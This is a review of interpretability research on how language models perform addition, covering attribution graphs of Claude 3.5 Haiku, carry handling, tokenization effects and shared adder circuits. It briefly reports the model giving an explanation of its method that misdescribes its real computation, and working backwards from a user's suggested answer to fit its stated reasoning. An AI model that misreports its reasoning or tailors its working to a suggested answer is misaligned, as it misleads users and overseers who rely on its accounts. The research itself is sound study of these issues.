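The method first replaces the MLP layers, because a single neuron in them often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of these layers. Each of its learned features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed output of that layer and every later one. Training penalises both inaccurate outputs and active features, so only about 235 of the Haiku transcoder's 30 million features are active on an average token. The transcoder and the original attention layers together form the replacement model.

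The replacement model makes mistakes, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's. They also freeze each head's attention pattern (how much it attends to each position) and the factors that rescale the stream between layers. On that prompt, the corrected model produces exactly the same output as Haiku.

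With these parts frozen, the input to any feature $t$ is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Tokens and error terms also contribute to the sum. Feature $t$ becomes active only if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" has a threshold of 2, and receives 1.0 from a feature for the 6 and 1.2 from a feature for the 9. The sum of 2.2 activates it, though neither contribution would be enough alone.

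An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so the researchers keep only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles. The graph describes the replacement model, so they check it against the original model by suppressing or swapping groups of features there.

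### Two routes to the answer

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which it answered without error, and plotted the feature's activation at the "=". The features form two main routes, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit:

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
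| Register a number to be added | Something near 57 | Something ending in 9 |
| Combine the two numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The numbers in the middle column are approximate because each of those features responds to a range of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues' fuller diagram splits this route into a low-precision and a moderate-precision path. The two routes together activate features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

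Neither route could give the answer by itself, but together they point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92. Once the last digit is known, the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. This also explains how the model can add without a separate step for carrying the 1. Adding the tens and ignoring the carry would give 85, which is too far from the estimate.

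The features in the middle row work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs them because a feature applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so it can't detect a total directly from the two numbers. Suppose one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs on these two sums add up to the same amount as its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because each pair of sums uses the same four numbers in the same positions. If the inputs on the first two sums are both above the threshold, the input on at least one of the other two must be too, and the feature would wrongly respond to a total of 4 or 6. The model avoids this by first detecting particular combinations, such as a 6 and a 9, and then grouping those whose totals end in the same digit.

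Many of these features match the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in neurons, but here the researchers could see how one rule feeds into another. They call the result a "Graph of Heuristics". The helix describes these features less completely, because the features for numbers that start with 9 or 95 aren't periodic.

A graph for one prompt might show something peculiar to that prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the fixed connections between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the "6 + 9" feature and a "7 + 8" feature.

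### Suppressing one route at a time

If the routes are separate, disrupting one should leave the other mostly intact. The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of the activations in a group of features, which is a stronger change than setting them to zero. Reversing the features for the final 6 in 36 suppressed the whole last-digit route, including the features for sums ending in 5, but hardly affected the estimate of 92. Reversing the features for the rough size of either number suppressed the estimate but hardly affected the last-digit route.

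With the 6 suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. When they suppressed the "6 + 9" feature itself, the model spread its probability over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if it still had the sum's approximate size but no reliable last digit.

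Some of this agreement was guaranteed in advance, because the tests also keep attention frozen, so lowering a feature lowers the direct input to the next one by a known amount. The informative results are the effects further along, especially on the answer, which Lindsey and colleagues regard as the most important check. The researchers also typically tried the intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero to change an answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. The tests are good evidence for two largely separate routes, but weaker evidence for any single arrow.

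### The same feature outside arithmetic

The "6 + 9" feature is also active in texts that don't look like sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement ended. The measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so minute 45 was a good prediction. The feature was also active in a table of costs that rose by roughly $9,000 per row, at the step from about $26,000 to $35,000.

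One surprising case is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. The graph for this prediction contains five features that also appear in ordinary sums, along with others for when the journal began. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature helps to produce the date. It is still unknown how the model recognises that a reference requires addition.

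Examples from ordinary text can also be misleading. The researchers at first looked only at texts in which the feature was active, and thought it represented sums ending in 5. When they plotted its activity over all 10,000 sums, they saw that it responds to the particular pair of digits. Few other topics allow such a complete check, so labels for features about harmful requests, for example, are probably less reliable.

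### The model's explanation of its method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the sum in an ordinary conversation and then asked how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as for the bare sum, so the wording of the question doesn't explain why Haiku's description differs from its computation.

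"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, nearly all of which describe how people do it. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. This didn't require the weights to follow the school method or the model to be able to describe what they do.

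The model's explanation is fluent and plausible, and its arithmetic is correct, but it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. It is partly accurate, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. This is only one example, and the researchers traced how the model produced the answer but not how it produced the explanation. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model had an accurate description and withheld it.

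The result also concerns an explanation given after the answer. When a model writes out its working first, later steps can depend on what it has written. Lindsey and colleagues found that such working sometimes matched the model's computation and sometimes didn't. When Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the graph showed that it did compute the square root of 64. When it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and the user suggested a final answer, it worked backwards from the suggestion to a value for the cosine that would fit.

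### What the graph leaves out

The largest weakness is that the replacement model only approximates Haiku. When Ameisen and colleagues tested an uncorrected replacement for a smaller research model with 18 layers, it chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. Haiku's transcoder is less accurate, with a reconstruction error of about 22% compared with 11.5% for the smaller model's.

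Adding error terms makes the two models' outputs match, but the models may still reach them in different ways. To test this, the researchers made the same change inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers. In another test, on 20 prompts, the researchers compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the actual effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which connections matter, particularly over short distances.

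The error terms hide part of the computation. They influence later features, but the graph has no arrows into them, so a trace that reaches one stops. In one example from the 18-layer model, the researchers could trace about 61% of the influence on the output back to words in the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. In a scrambled request for malicious software, error terms made up almost all the nodes on the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. For 36 + 59, they found a coherent route despite the errors, but the error terms could still hide a further contribution, even one involving a carry.

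Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't show why an attention head fetched information about the 6, only that the information reached the "=". This matters less for a short sum than for a task that depends on finding the right word. When a passage about "Aunt Sally" ends with another "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, but not how it picked out that name.

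Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as successes that still capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Later methods and newer models

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to attention. An attention head computes how much to attend from one position to another by multiplying a quantity from the first by a quantity from the second. Describing each position as a sum of features splits this product into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. In the "Aunt Sally" example, one important pair linked features for aunts' and uncles' names at both positions.

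The researchers also asked Haiku whether 18 + 5 = 23. A feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5, active at the "23", interacted with the "5" in the question. One set of heads attended more when the two matched, and another when they didn't, as in 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers found no clear sign that Haiku first worked out the sum and then compared the results. They confirmed by intervention that these heads affect yes-or-no answers to a question about a banana's colour, but for the sum they only observed the pattern. If the pattern holds up, Haiku checks a sum differently from how it computes one.

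The extension uses features of the residual stream instead of a transcoder, so contributions through the MLP layers are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Error terms remain, and the method doesn't automatically explain why a head ignored other positions. But it can give strong causal results. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Haiku gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user stated a harmful purpose. Its accuracy had fallen from 100% to 48%, and suppressing one refusal feature that steers attention away from the right answer raised it to 93%. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), which proposes another way to split up query-key products, still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

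Arora and colleagues avoid the error terms by tracing circuits directly through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without a second network that approximates them. They found that neurons work as well as learned features, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons substantially worse. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the comparisons used different models and measures. Arora and colleagues reproduced another of the Haiku examples, in which the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the state capital, but they did not reproduce the addition example. Their method also freezes attention patterns when it estimates each neuron's influence.

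Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than two years old and several generations behind Anthropic's current models. Kamath's and Goel's groups used it again, as did a 2026 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, that presented a tool for examining attention heads. None of these studies traces 36 + 59 in a newer Claude model, so it's unclear whether current ones add the same way.

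Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to decompose models fully and towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning. One of the team's newer tools, the Jacobian lens, identifies the concepts represented at each intermediate layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that more reliably finds the intermediate values a model uses. Such a lens could show whether a newer model represents "near 92" or "ends in 5" on its way to 95, but finding out how those steps connect would still require tracing a circuit.

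## How language models carry from one digit to the next

The sums in the last two sections were short enough for a model to give the whole answer as one token. A longer answer takes several tokens, and a model that writes the leading digits first needs carries from columns it hasn't reached yet. Small transformers trained only on arithmetic can learn to work out long chains of carries in advance, but general language models seem to do this only partly.

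### Numbers stored digit by digit

Language models' mistakes in addition suggest that they store a number such as 833 as the separate digits 8, 3 and 3 rather than as one quantity. If a model stored a quantity slightly wrongly, its answers would be close in value, such as 831 or 834. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that on 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, models are more likely to answer 633 or 823, which are far off in value but have only one wrong digit. When Llama 3 8B added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the units.

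Levy and Geva then trained probes that place each digit on a circle with ten points. Together, these probes recovered every digit in 91% of unseen numbers for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle almost always failed. Mistral reads one digit per token, but Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so its representation of separate digits doesn't simply come from how it splits its input.

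Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses these digits by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. Moving the number along a straight line instead worked in less than 1% of cases. The digit circles therefore affect the model's answers, but the model probably stores numbers in other ways too.

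The digit circles also resemble the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted. The circle for the tens digit completes one turn every 100 numbers, like the helix's slowest circle, but moves in ten steps instead of smoothly. A probe could probably read digits from a helix, so these results don't rule one out.

### Groups of neurons for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues asked whether models also compute each digit separately. They looked for MLP neurons whose activity depends on one column of the sum. A neuron gets a high Fisher score for the units column if its activation is similar across sums with the same units digits, such as 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, but different when those digits change. The team scored neurons on 1,000 sums without carries and assigned neurons that scored above a threshold to a units, tens or hundreds group.

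They then patched one group at a time. If the units group takes its activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer to 347 + 231 should change from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, patching produced the intended combination of digits in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The other digits mostly stayed the same, although patching the units sometimes also changed the tens. In the larger Llama 3 70B, patching succeeded in only 15–34% of cases.

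These groups are much larger than the circuits in earlier sections. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5%. The two accounts are still compatible, because some of the highest-scoring neurons follow heuristics that suit their group. For example, one neuron in the units group responds to even answers, and one in the hundreds group responds to answers from 900 to 999.

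The team next tested whether patching a digit also transfers its carry. They patched the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. In the first sum, the units add up to 7 + 5 = 12, which gives a digit of 2 and a carry of 1. If the patch transfers only the digit, the answer should be 572, and if it also transfers the carry, 582. Over 200 such pairs, the digit-only answer gained much more probability than the answer with the carry. Carries from the tens to the hundreds gave the same result.

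In Llama 3 8B, then, patching the units group mostly changes the units digit without carrying into the tens. The model must handle carries somewhere, since it gets nearly all three-digit sums right. During the patch, neurons outside the units group were still processing 347 + 231, which has no carry, and they may have determined the tens digit. The search could also have missed neurons that respond only to carries, because none of the 1,000 sums involved a carry.

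### Looking one digit ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied carries in Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models, which generate one digit per token. They trained probes to predict each digit of a three-digit answer from the activations just before the models generated the first digit. The probes predicted the first digit reliably and the second less well, but their accuracy on the third was below 24%, compared with 10% for guessing.

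The researchers proposed that models look only one column ahead. If the digits in that column sum to $t$, and the largest carry that could enter it is $c_{\max}$, then the carry out of it is one of two values:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{or}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. If the two values are equal, the model has its carry, and if they differ, it has to guess.

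In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, so they produce a carry regardless of the units, and the answer starts with 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the answer starts with 4 if the units produce a carry and with 3 if they don't. The units sum to 7 + 5 = 12, so the answer is 402, but a model can't determine the first digit without using the units.

The models' accuracy on the first digit broadly follows this prediction:

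| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't sum to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, units don't carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

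However, the accuracies in the last two rows are too high for a model that ignores the units. Such a model couldn't tell these two kinds of sum apart, so if it guessed a carry 77% of the time, it would be right on 77% of the first kind but only 23% of the second. All three models do much better than that, so they must get some information from the units. One-digit lookahead is better understood as a description of where the models become unreliable than as a strict limit.

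Adding more numbers makes the problem worse, because carries can be larger. With four numbers, the units column can carry anything from 0 to 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits sum to 28, so the tens column could carry 2 or 3, depending on the carry from the units. Baeumel and colleagues predicted that models would get the first digit right 97% of the time with two numbers, 88% with four and 66% with eight. The models' measured accuracy fell in a similar way, but was lower than predicted for the longest sums.

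These predictions treat every possible column sum as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 is more common than a sum of 0 or 18, and correcting for this gives 95%, 85% and 65%. Gemma 2 9B got 98.8% with two numbers, which is above both predictions and again suggests that it looks further than one column.

The researchers also found where Gemma 2 9B gets the carry for the next column. While the model prepares the hundreds digit, it has a group of neurons for the tens in layers 28 to 31 but none for the units. The researchers patched the tens group's activations from 347 + 482 = 829, which has a carry from the tens, into 347 + 231 = 578, which has none. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8.

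The carry does transfer in Gemma, although the same pair of sums gave the opposite result in Llama. The difference makes sense because Llama writes all three digits at once, so its tens group helps write the tens digit, while Gemma isn't writing that digit yet and needs the tens only for their carry. A matched control with different tens digits but no carry would make the result more convincing.

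### The carry as a quantity

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for this partial lookahead. They studied Qwen3-4B, which also writes one digit at a time, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a "carry potential", which counts the next column as tenths, the one after as hundredths, and so on:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

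Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part of $\Phi$. For the first digit of 147 + 255, $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 252, it is 0.99, so the carry is 0. One of the hand-set models on Papailiopoulos's leaderboard uses the same weighting, but with high-precision numbers. A language model with a noisy estimate of $\Phi$ will easily confuse 0.99 with 1.02.

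Qwen's errors clustered where the potential was close to a whole number. A noise model with a standard deviation of 0.05 fitted the error rates fairly well ($R^2$ = 0.80). With two numbers and random digits, that much noise would give 69% accuracy on sums like 246 + 155 and 76% on sums like 256 + 142. Gemma 2 2B got 68% and 75%. The close match may be luck, since the noise level comes from a different model and task, but it shows how a model could use the units digits unreliably.

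Wen and colleagues also mapped Qwen's activations in the last layer. These form ten clusters, one for each digit, and each cluster splits into three according to the incoming carry. Activations with the same column sum lie along a path through neighbouring clusters. For example, a column sum of 1 leads to the digits 1, 2 and 3 as the carry rises from 0 to 2. The activations for most wrong answers lie between clusters, where the carry is ambiguous.

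Pushing an activation along one of these paths changed the digit, and activations near a boundary needed a smaller push. This is weak evidence about how the model carries, because in the last layer any push from the "4" cluster towards the "5" cluster should favour 5. In a more informative test, the researchers calculated digits from two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry, and got 86.7% right. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they replaced the carry probe's output with the true carry, but only to 90.5% when they replaced the column-sum probe's output with the true sum. The model's carry therefore seems less reliable than its column sums. Wen and colleagues have not located the circuit that produces either.

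### How tokens change the problem

Llama 3 can resolve carries within a three-digit token but has similar trouble with carries between tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it has to write 223 before 016. The hundreds digits sum to 9, so the last digit of 223 depends on a carry from the tens. Llama 3 70B got this digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of sums with a carry from the hundreds and 48% of sums with a carry from the tens.

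Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models use tokens of up to three digits. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes how Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. This can misalign the columns. In 5555 + 5555 = 11110, each 5555 splits into 555 and 5, but the answer splits into 111 and 10. Grouping from the right keeps the columns aligned, and earlier work found that it improves accuracy. Commas in the usual places can have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), some models added numbers with commas at least as well as numbers without them, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with commas.

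In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers on three-digit sums, separately varying whether the question and the answer used one token per number or one per digit. Training was faster and more reliable when the answer was split into digits, whether or not the question was. Splitting the question still had some effect. Among models that wrote the answer as one token, the best reached 98.9% accuracy when the question was split and 85.3% when it was not.

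The same experiment suggests why lookahead is limited. When models wrote the units digit first, probes found almost no trace of later digits. When they wrote the leading digit first, probes could read the second digit 29% of the time in one kind of model and 69% in another. Training rewards a model only for the digit it is writing, so it learns about later digits only as far as they help it predict the current one.

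### Errors in long sums

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested commercial models on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each, asking for just the answer. Accuracy fell with length in every model, and most errors were of two kinds. In a close-carry error, the model carries from a column that sums to 9 or fails to carry from one that sums to 10, so the first wrong digit is off by one. These sums include any carry into the column. For example, a model that answers 302 to 147 + 255 has failed to carry from the tens column, where 4 + 5 plus the carried 1 makes 10. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways, as if it were adding 5,555,550 + 123,456 instead of 555,555 + 123,456.

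Carry errors and misaligned numbers together made up 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% by GPT-5. Claude mostly made carry errors, while Gemini and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits. But models with one token per digit misaligned numbers more often overall, so three-digit tokens may also help with alignment.

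Carry errors looked largely independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it gets all $n$ right with probability $(1-p)^n$. A 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries, so an error rate of 2% on each would leave 74% of such sums without a carry error. This formula fitted Gemma 3 27B well, though several other models were more accurate on the last close carry.

Newer models that write out their reasoning do much better. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested several in October 2026, with 20 sums at each length:

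| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Many failures on the longest sums happened because the model ran out of the 32,768 tokens allowed for its reasoning and answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out, and their few errors were complete answers with wrong digits.

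Tests on random sums can also miss a weakness with carries. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write addition circuits directly into two small Qwen models. All ten circuits were perfect on random sums of up to 30 digits, but the agent warned in its reports that they could fail when five to eight columns in a row each summed to 9. Only about one random 30-digit sum in 4,000 contains a run of five such columns.

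### Written-out working

A model that writes out each column can read the carry from the previous column in its own text instead of working it out in advance. But every step has to be right, and the working has to fit within the token limit. Rivadeneira Quintero found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, reasoning step by step, solved 15% of 15-digit sums and no 20-digit sums. On the 20-digit sums, it nearly always ran out of its 1,536 tokens.

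Long chains of carries are no longer necessarily the hardest cases. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared three versions of a model that writes out its calculations. The three versions got 96.8–100% of sums right when a carry passed through every column, but only 65.6–73.8% when the digits looked likely to produce a long chain but didn't. The sums with full chains were less varied, which may have made them easier.

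When a language model writes out its reasoning, each step can depend on everything before it, so success on short sums doesn't guarantee success on longer ones. Mohsenvand removed this dependence by showing a small model only one column and its incoming carry at a time. Addition then has 242 possible inputs, and the model gave the right output for all of them. That guarantees correct sums of any length, provided the ordinary program that lays out the numbers and moves from column to column also works.

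## Whether one addition circuit serves several tasks

A network that has to add in several situations could learn one adder and send different numbers to it, or it could learn a separate adder for each situation. Small transformers trained on arithmetic share some parts between tasks, since they reuse addition nodes for subtraction. Of three other experiments that looked for a shared adder, one found that networks learned the same sum twice, and two found that a single adder was used for different kinds of question.

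### Learning which weights to keep

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among a network's individual weights. They considered neurons too coarse, because two computations can reach the same neuron through different weights.

Researchers first train a network on a full task, such as adding and multiplying, and freeze its weights. Then they pick part of the task, such as addition, and learn a mask, a set of on-off switches with one for each weight. Each switch starts with a 90% chance of being on. Training adjusts these chances to keep the answers to addition questions right, while a penalty pushes every switch towards off. The final mask keeps the weights whose switches are more likely to be on than off. The switches have no settings in between, because a mask that could rescale weights might change what the network computes.

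If the penalty is too weak, the mask keeps weights that addition doesn't need, which makes unrelated tasks appear to share weights, but too strong a penalty deletes weights that addition needs. Csordás and colleagues set the penalty by learning a mask for the full task and raising the penalty to just below the point where accuracy began to drop.

Specialisation means that the network uses different weights for very different functions, and reuse means that it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function. The main test for both is to invert a mask, which removes the weights it had kept and restores the others. If some weights serve only addition, removing them should ruin addition and leave multiplication intact.

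### The same sum, learned twice

To test specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks both to add and to multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100. The two operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which to perform. They tested an LSTM and a feedforward network, which passes its input once through a stack of layers. In both networks, the operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between.

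The weights for addition and multiplication were only partly separate. In the feedforward network, removing the addition weights cut accuracy to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and removing those cut accuracy to 17% on multiplication and 20% on addition. In the LSTM, removing either set left accuracy on both operations at 6% or less.

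To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, both modulo 100. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs but was otherwise the same task, so one adder could have handled both. Removing the weights for one sum gave these results:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |
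| LSTM | Those for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

Removing the circuit for one sum barely affected the other, so the networks had learned a separate addition circuit for each. The feedforward network received only one pair of numbers at a time, and an LSTM that did the same gave similar results, so the need to compute both sums at once doesn't explain the duplication.

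The networks may have had more than two adders, though. When the researchers removed one sum's weights from only the middle layers, accuracy stayed at about 90% on both sums, so those layers contained spare weights that could do the same job. Because of the penalty, a mask tends to keep one sufficient set of weights and drop the spares. Two masks could therefore keep different sets even if both sums normally use all of them. The experiment shows that the networks contained independent adders, but it is weaker evidence that each sum had its own.

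The method can detect sharing when it exists. Csordás and colleagues replaced the input and output weights of one sum with those of the other, so that the middle layers received both sums in the same form. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely in those layers. This also shows that an adder trained on one pair of numbers can add the other pair if it receives them in the same form.

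Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in getting both pairs of numbers to the same addition circuit. In an ordinary network, the same weights have to move information and transform it, and learning to deliver both pairs in a common form seems to be harder than learning to add again. They saw something similar when they trained one network on a series of handwritten digit tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. The network could have learned a new first layer to undo each shuffle and reused the rest, but the tasks shared less than 20% of their weights until the network ran short of unused ones.

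### Whether a mask can create an ability

Learning a mask is a form of training, so it might assemble an adder from weights that the network never used that way. This is a serious possibility because masks can make even untrained networks classify images. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that masks chosen by a simple rule brought networks with random weights to 80% accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they reached only 24%. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that a masked network with random weights performed as well as a trained network without a mask.

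Random networks can also add without a mask. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the attention and MLP layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding. These transformers typically reached 100% accuracy on unseen sums, both for addition modulo 199 and ten-digit addition with the digits reversed.

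Training had encoded numbers so that the random layers happened to add them. The encoding placed numbers on circles, as in fully trained networks. Zhong and Andreas consider the result similar to the Clock, although one of the two measurements they cite, a gradient symmetricity of 0.88, is closer to the Pizza's. The layers had to be wide for this to work. With vectors of 16 numbers instead of 1,024, accuracy on modular addition was 1.3%, while a fully trained network of that size reached 97.2%.

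A good control is to learn masks on an untrained network and see which results still appear. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did this in *Break It Down* for networks that had to find the odd one out among four images or sentences. In one task, three images showed a shape both inside and touching another, and the fourth broke one of these conditions. They learned a mask for each condition, then tested the network with only the weights it kept and again without those weights.

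Masks on untrained networks also produced subnetworks that detected one condition and not the other, so finding such a subnetwork in a trained network is weak evidence that the network itself works that way. Removing the subnetwork's weights was more informative. In trained networks, this generally hurt performance on the subnetwork's own condition more than on the other. In untrained image networks, performance on both conditions fell to chance, and in untrained language models, performance on the other condition often fell more.

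Even so, three of the six results for the main image network did not differ significantly from those for untrained networks. The difference was significant for all four results from BERT-Small, a small language model that had to detect errors such as a singular subject with a plural verb.

Csordás and colleagues also checked for the problem by applying a finished mask to only the first or second half of a network's layers. If the mask had changed how the network computes, the two halves should no longer work together. Accuracy fell only slightly in every case except the large feedforward network on the double-sum task with its early layers masked. A smaller version of that network showed no such problem. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the large network combined several parallel routes and that the mask cut some of them in half, which would be consistent with the spare adders.

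The main results also rely on removing weights, not just on finding a subnetwork that can add. Removing the adder's weights ruins the network's performance on one sum but not the other, and this would be unexplained if the adder existed only because of the mask.

### One adder for numbers and variables

Exoo and colleagues studied a task in which the numbers to add can be given directly or through variables. Their transformer reads prompts such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=" and gives the answer modulo 59, here 36. It has two layers with one attention head each, and only the second layer has an MLP.

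To test whether the model had learned a general method, the researchers left about 30% of the possible number pairs out of the training data in every form. If 1 + 3 was missing, so was "c=3, 1+c". They also left out certain variables in certain positions, so the model might see 14+b but never b+14. The model got 99.4% right on the missing pairs and 99.6% on the missing arrangements.

The route from a variable to its value takes two steps:

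1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the 17 picks up a label for "b". The "=" attends to the two items being added, so it picks up the same label.
2. In the second layer, the "=" attends to the number whose label matches, and copies the 17.

If an addition problem contains a plain number, the "=" token attends to it directly. Either way, the MLP receives the sum of two vectors, one for each number. Exoo and colleagues compared these inputs across prompts that led to the same addition in different formats, and found that they pointed in almost the same direction. The MLP then adds the numbers using periodic features, as the small networks trained only on modular addition do.

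The researchers also tested the adder by itself, passing the embeddings of two numbers through only the second attention head's copying step, the MLP and the unembedding. This path got 99.94% of all 3,481 pairs right, with about two errors. Nothing in the path could look up a variable, so the model keeps lookup and addition largely separate.

The order of learning is also consistent with a shared adder. The model learned to add plain numbers in roughly the first 5,000 training steps, when its variable lookup was only beginning to form. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, the "=" token began to attend to both items being added even when one was a variable, and accuracy on sums with variables jumped. The model still had trouble with sums that had the variable "b" on the right until about step 16,000.

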